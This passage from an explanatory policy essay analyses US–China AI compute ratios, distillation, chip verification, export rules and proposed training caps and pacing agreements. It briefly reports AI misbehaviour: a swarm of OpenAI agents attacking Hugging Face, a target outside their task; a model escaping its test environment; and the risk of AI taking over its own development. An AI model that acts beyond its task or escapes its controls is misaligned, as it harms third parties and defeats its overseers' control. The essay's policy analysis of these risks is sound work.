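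The measured lags are shorter than ten months. Most are for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and many of the best of these come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the leading open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about three months in October 2025, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Chinese models as a group have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch headline that a user called gmays posted on a technology forum, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*.

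If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lag of four months corresponds to an effective compute ratio of about 2.5:1, and seven months to about 5:1. If the real ratio is 10:1, the followers must be making up the remaining factor of two to four by other means. This fits Epoch's view that copying from stronger models cuts the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold. But it is weak evidence, because other plausible assumptions would produce the same lag.

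A lag would be a poor unit to write into a treaty. Nobody can measure today's lag until the follower catches up with today's leader, and a single release can change how large it appears. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, though these were not necessarily tests of cyber capability. A government could also make its country look further behind by keeping its best model secret. The same lag can also represent different ratios, since six months is about 4:1 when growth is 15-fold a year and 7:1 when it is 50-fold.

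The lag may also grow. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Under the formula, a rise in the compute ratio from 10:1 to 30:1 would lengthen the lag by about five months.

### Published weights and distillation

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any state can download the model without training it or acquiring more compute. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A limit on training would not stop a state from using such a model, though a limit on chips would still restrict how many copies it could run.

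In distillation, a developer uses a strong model to generate many answers and trains a weaker model on them. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Larger models can gain in the same way. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 94% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where R1 scored 97%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 84% on MATH, but only 34% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72%.

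Distillation works best on narrow skills, and smaller models lose more of their teacher's abilities. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept all its teacher's broad abilities. Distillation also cannot take a country past the leader it copies from, and developers probably still need large-scale trial-and-error training of their own to build strong reasoning. But distillation takes little data. Ho cites about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) as enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

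A compute ratio therefore holds back the weaker side only as long as the stronger side keeps its models to itself. American companies can do part of this by selling their best models only to selected customers. If they sell a model to the general public, they cannot be sure that no rival trains on its answers.

### Verifying chips and their use

The estimates above rest on customs records, company accounts, satellite pictures and court cases. An agreement would need firmer evidence, and would have to establish separately how many chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for.

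Chip production is the easiest to check, at least outside China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A count at its factories, like the American inspections at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty, would therefore cover most of the new supply. But it would not include chips made in China. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis said about 800,000.

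Locating chips is harder because they are small and valuable. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. A physical count can reveal that about 50,000 chips are missing, but not where they went. Epoch thinks investigators have detected only about a quarter of smuggled chips, and it puts the total smuggled at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The difference between those two figures is about 16 times the size of the Horinger site in August 2026.

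Phillips-Robins and Tan are sceptical of a proposal in Congress to have American intelligence agencies estimate the compute ratio each year. The agencies are not set up to collect this kind of commercial information, and because chips last for years, an error would affect the balance long after someone corrected it.

Use is the hardest of the three to verify. Working cooling towers look much the same whether a data center's chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. When chips are rented, the cloud company at least knows which account is using them. ChinaTalk argues that American law should require cloud companies to identify their customers, a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It says the four big American cloud providers declined to tell it what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China.

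Knowing the customer would still not reveal the size of a training run. The data centre or the chips would have to record the work done, so that inspectors could compare the records with the developer's account of how it trained each model. The inspectors would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and would have to be sure that the records covered every chip.

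## 2023–26: ratios and equal limits proposed for AI

A government that controls the supply of AI chips can limit another country's share of them without signing an agreement. The United States has written two such limits into its export rules, one for much of the world and one for China.

### Shares set by export rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework, usually called the diffusion rule, that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced American chips almost freely, and China and other rivals could buy practically none. Each country in between could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, so India and Iceland had the same allowance. This equal ceiling did not apply to the United States, which set it.

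The Commerce Department withdrew the framework that May, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that any replacement should keep the tiers, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and do more to stop smuggling to China.

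The limit for China followed Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 there, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) explains. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory. The rule, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Washington had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips, but it now decides case by case.

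The rule applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out. It limits their memory speed and their total processing performance, or TPP, which must be under 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about 2,000 trillion in 8-bit, so its TPP is about 16,000 either way. TPP therefore avoids the confusion between 8-bit and 16-bit figures that distorts some comparisons of national compute.

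The quantity limit looks like a ratio. An exporter must show that the total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it may send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. Phillips-Robins and Tan mention reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million, which Nvidia could supply only if it had shipped more than 4 million for use in the United States.

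A 2:1 ratio for one chip does little to determine the ratio between the two countries' total computing power. Suppose the United States holds 10 million H100-equivalents and China 1 million. If 2 million of the American chips are H200s, China may buy 1 million, and the overall ratio falls from 10:1 to 5:1. If only 200,000 are H200s, China may buy 100,000, and the ratio falls only to about 9:1. The bureau says its conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed American ones in a way that harms national security, which is a much weaker aim than keeping a lead of a particular size.

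Phillips-Robins and Tan would aim for a fixed lead instead. They propose tying the quality of exported chips to what Chinese factories can make. If the United States has U units of compute, China makes C units for itself, and Washington wants a ratio of R:1, the United States can export up to U/R − C units. With 1,000 American units and a target of 10:1, it could sell China 60 units if Chinese factories have made 40, and 30 if they have made 70. C is hard to estimate, and estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

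Neither export rule is an agreed ratio. At the Washington conference the United States scrapped its own ships in return for limits on others, but under these rules it can hold as many chips as it likes. China has promised nothing in return, and can build or smuggle as many as it can manage. The United States can also change the terms alone, whereas a party to the Washington Naval Treaty had to give two years' notice before withdrawing. The H200 rule took effect without a period for public comment, and officials can refuse a licence even if the exporter meets every condition. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Washington announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

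Treaty drafters could still use the rule as a model. It has a unit of account and a baseline, and it provides for inspection by requiring an independent laboratory to test a sample of each shipment before it leaves. That laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, however, and a treaty would need one that both governments trusted.

### One training cap for everybody

Other proposals limit training runs instead of chips. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap. No country would let anyone develop an AI system using more than an agreed amount of computation. The draft also called for talks on an international agency to enforce the cap, and for a promise to avoid an AI arms race.

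The fullest version comes from four researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. Their limits apply to every country and every developer:

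| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

These are example figures, and they are low. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is four times the upper figure. The agreement is meant to preserve access to current AI, so nobody would have to delete R1 or any other finished model.

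To enforce the thresholds, the governments would find existing chips and gather them at monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s elsewhere, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit fits the lower threshold well, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, which anyone may do unmonitored, and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

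Because better software would make the cap less effective, the agreement would also ban research that advances frontier AI or weakens verification. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs, since a new algorithm would be evidence of banned research.

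The United States and China would be the first members of a council that governs the agreement. Countries that stayed out would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and eventually any other measures the members chose to disrupt a dangerous project. MIRI's writers believe the scheme would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but that further progress in AI would weaken it. They also say the political will does not yet exist.

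### Slowing down without losing the lead

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed something looser. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The other was an incident that July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. His plan has three steps:

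1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want to halt training, and he expects that a coordinated slowdown would preserve the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports restrictions on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These would also protect Anthropic's business, since it has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again called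 for both talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". He also proposed speed limits in American law to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development.

The United States can gain no more time by slowing down alone than the length of its lead. Suppose A has ten times B's effective compute and both grow 15-fold a year, which puts B about ten months behind. If A slows to fivefold growth and B does not, B catches up after about 25 months. At full speed, A would have reached that level after 15 months, so slowing down gained it ten months, the same as its original lead. Slowing by a different amount changes when B catches up but not the time gained, because B reaches every level ten months after A would have at full speed.

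Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain around six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. On these assumptions, he needs either restraint from China or a longer lead, which may be why he wants to keep export controls.

An equal speed limit for both countries would not be neutral either, because it would put the follower further behind in time. If A and B both accept slower growth, the ratio between them stays at 10:1, but the follower needs longer to reach the leader's current level. That lag grows from ten months at 15-fold annual growth to 25 months at threefold.

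Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal, an exchange their subtitle describes as "Trade Throttling for Pacing". This resembles Hughes's use of his half-built battleships, although he offered to destroy his own country's ships.

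The history of arms limitation supports their claim, with some qualifications. Japan accepted a 60% ratio for twelve years before it demanded a common upper limit, and the Jackson amendment came only months after an unequal freeze that was meant to last just five years. Governments have accepted second place for a while, usually in exchange for something else. This leaves a possible overlap with Amodei's plan, since China might tolerate a lag for a fixed term if it gained access to chips. But Amodei does not want to sell China the chips.

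### Is one cap for all an equal limit?

A rule that forbids everyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP looks as equal as a limit can be. It treats the two countries equally in practice only if four things are true:

1. A FLOP is worth the same to both.
2. The models and chips they already have give neither an advantage.
3. The cap leaves no unlimited route to better AI.
4. Each country can see whether the other complies.

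Counting FLOP avoids the naval dispute over the value of an 8-inch gun, because an arithmetic operation is the same everywhere. The results still depend on software. If country B's methods are a third as efficient as country A's, B's best permitted model will be about as good as one A could train with 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's ban on research would stop B from closing this gap through its own research. MIRI's list of approved methods might close it if both countries could read the list and A's best methods were on it, but A would then be giving away trade secrets.

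**Existing models and chips.** Here the claim of equality is plainly false. Suppose that A's best model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and B's 4 × 10²⁴, Epoch's rough figures for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and that each country may keep what it has:

| Cap on new runs (FLOP) | What A may do | What B may do | Largest models, A to B, once both reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Keep its model | Keep its model | 10:1 |
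| 10²⁵ | Keep its model | Train one 2.5 times as large | 4:1 |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | Train another as large | Train one ten times as large | 1:1 |
| 10²⁶ | Train one 2.5 times as large | Train one 25 times as large | 1:1 |

A cap below both countries' best models, such as the MIRI threshold, is effectively a freeze. Only a cap at or above the leader's best model works as an equal ceiling, but it would allow the systems that MIRI wants to prevent.

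Downloadable models narrow the gap somewhat but do not remove it, because the best American models are closed. A side with ten times as many chips can also run ten times as many copies of the same model, and the agreement would gather chips at monitored sites but not redistribute them.

A delay between signing and enforcement would make the inequality worse. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 300 times the proposed cap, so the party with the larger cluster would have a strong incentive to train before enforcement began. An AI treaty would have to apply from the day of signature, as the 1972 freeze did, or set a date after which new models would not be protected.

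MIRI's scheme uses a research ban and monitoring to close most of the ways around a training cap. The main one left is the use of existing models, which favours the country with more chips. The scheme also exempts safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so the parties would have to decide whether software that recognises targets for a drone is narrow enough. They could be tempted to exploit the exemption, much as navies built more cruisers after the 1922 Washington treaty limited battleships.

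**Seeing compliance.** Small hidden clusters can do a great deal under a low cap. At 40% of its rated speed, one H100 does about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in half a year:

| Secret run, finished in six months | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 160 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 16,000 |

Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The largest cluster in the table would use 2.4% of them.

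The first two rows are less alarming than they look because everyone may keep using larger models. Anyone who secretly trained a model of 10²⁵ FLOP would gain little unless they had also found better methods. Letting parties keep their large models makes the cap unequal, but it also makes small violations less useful. If the parties destroyed those models to make the cap fair, a secret run of the same size would give the cheat a serious advantage.

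### Who gains from a freeze, and who from a ceiling

A freeze on chips would lock in the present American lead, whether the true figure is 5:1 or 14:1. Compared with no agreement, however, a freeze might benefit China. Huawei makes so much less AI compute than Nvidia that the ratio would probably widen without a treaty, as the naval ratio would have widened against Japan after 1921. This could reverse within a decade. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American hold on key chip technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If Chinese factories catch up, a freeze signed now would prevent China from closing the gap.

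The effect of an equal ceiling depends on where it is set. If the United States had 100 units of compute and China had 10, a ceiling of 10 would make the United States give up 90, which no American government is likely to accept. A ceiling of 100 would require no American cuts at first and would let China add 90 units, but China would have to get the chips from somewhere. If the United States kept its export controls, China would have a right it could not use. In 1974 the United States had a right to more launchers that it chose not to use, and James Schlesinger thought the right was worth having anyway. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for the chips as well.

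The resulting preferences are hard to reconcile. The United States would probably prefer a freeze on current models or a low cap that exempts them, while China would probably prefer a high common cap and an end to export controls. People who fear the technology itself want a low cap regardless of which country benefits.

### The case against any limit

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and the physicist Michael Hochberg reject all of these. Their argument has several parts:

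- AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief and plan a fraud on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see.
- The competition is over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which suits inspections or ceilings.
- American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, while China's leaders would make sure that Chinese ones ignored it.
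- China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.
- Germany violated the Versailles Treaty, and the Soviet Union had a poor record of compliance.

They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent as broadly as possible, and to move as fast as it can. They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section with the first two of these points, based on a conversation with one of them.

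The point about unequal enforcement is the hardest to answer. An American company that broke a training cap would risk lawsuits, leaks and hostile journalists. A Chinese company with its government's approval would risk much less. Still, the record on cheating is more mixed than they suggest. American aircraft carriers exceeded the Washington limits too, and the Soviet Union destroyed its medium-range missiles under the INF Treaty with inspectors present. The winners of the First World War imposed Versailles on Germany, so it is better evidence about limits that one side never wanted than about negotiated ones.

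Their claim that nobody can inspect AI fits badly with their own policy. To deny China chips, the United States has to know where the chips are, which is most of what it would need to enforce a ceiling. They acknowledge that the present controls are being evaded. Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought access to such chips through cloud services. An export ban has to overcome these problems against China's wishes, whereas under a treaty China might help, though perhaps not honestly. Their objection is much stronger for activity inside data centres, which would have to be monitored under a training cap but not under an export control.

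The claim about who gains from a slowdown holds only if China cheats or the limit lets it catch up. If both sides complied with a low cap that exempted existing models, China would stay behind.

### Chinese views

The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. It also said the aim was to protect American dominance and exclude China from global governance of AI. Dodge and Hochberg think limits are a Chinese device to hold back the leader, while the Global Times presents them as an American device to hold back the follower. Each could be right about a particular limit, since a ceiling that only America obeyed would hold back the leader, and a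 slowdown combined with chip controls would hold back the follower.

Xi has put the Chinese position more mildly. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices, praised open-source models and offered help to developing countries. China's official 2025 plan had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

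These statements are about access to the technology and a voice in the rules, and none includes a number. China takes a similar position on nuclear weapons, saying that the countries with the most should cut first. But in these AI statements, it has not asked the United States to cut anything. It objects to being kept from growing, as Japan did by 1934.

Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) gives one anecdotal example of a Chinese view of the Soviet precedent. Its American writer told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse, but a government that connects the two will not find SALT an attractive model.

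### Talks without numbers

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would leave limits out at the start. The two governments could share information about AI risks and ways to assess and reduce them, with no expectation of an agreement yet. They could compare notes on how a model escaped its test environment, for example, without having to agree on who is ahead. But these talks would not slow anyone down, and if AI progress is as fast as Amodei fears, the governments could still be exchanging information when the models they worry about arrive.

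American and Chinese teams held their first dialogue on AI in the United States in September 2026, chaired by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

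The talks are part of the two countries' trade consultations, so the officials who would discuss AI limits also deal with trade disputes. That could make it easier to exchange chips for restraint. But after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the dispute over chips as unresolved.

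Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. In September he had rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). If he thinks only one side can win, he has little reason to sign a limit that lets the other side draw level.

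The most specific result from Shenzhen was a rule about conduct. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A duty of this kind needs no ratio, because a country can observe it however many chips it has. It is also very hard to check, and neither account mentions a way to do so.

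Gilad Abiri's 2026 article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), suggested that the talks should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Identical duties before release would also avoid a comparison of national strength, but they might burden one country more than the other. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and a developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A strict duty to prevent misuse would therefore be harder for the developers of these models to meet than for an American company that sells access to a model on its own servers.

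United Daily News reported that the next round was to take place on 27 November and that the two sides had been working out the agenda and participants. That date would have met the deadline set in September. The meeting has not been confirmed.
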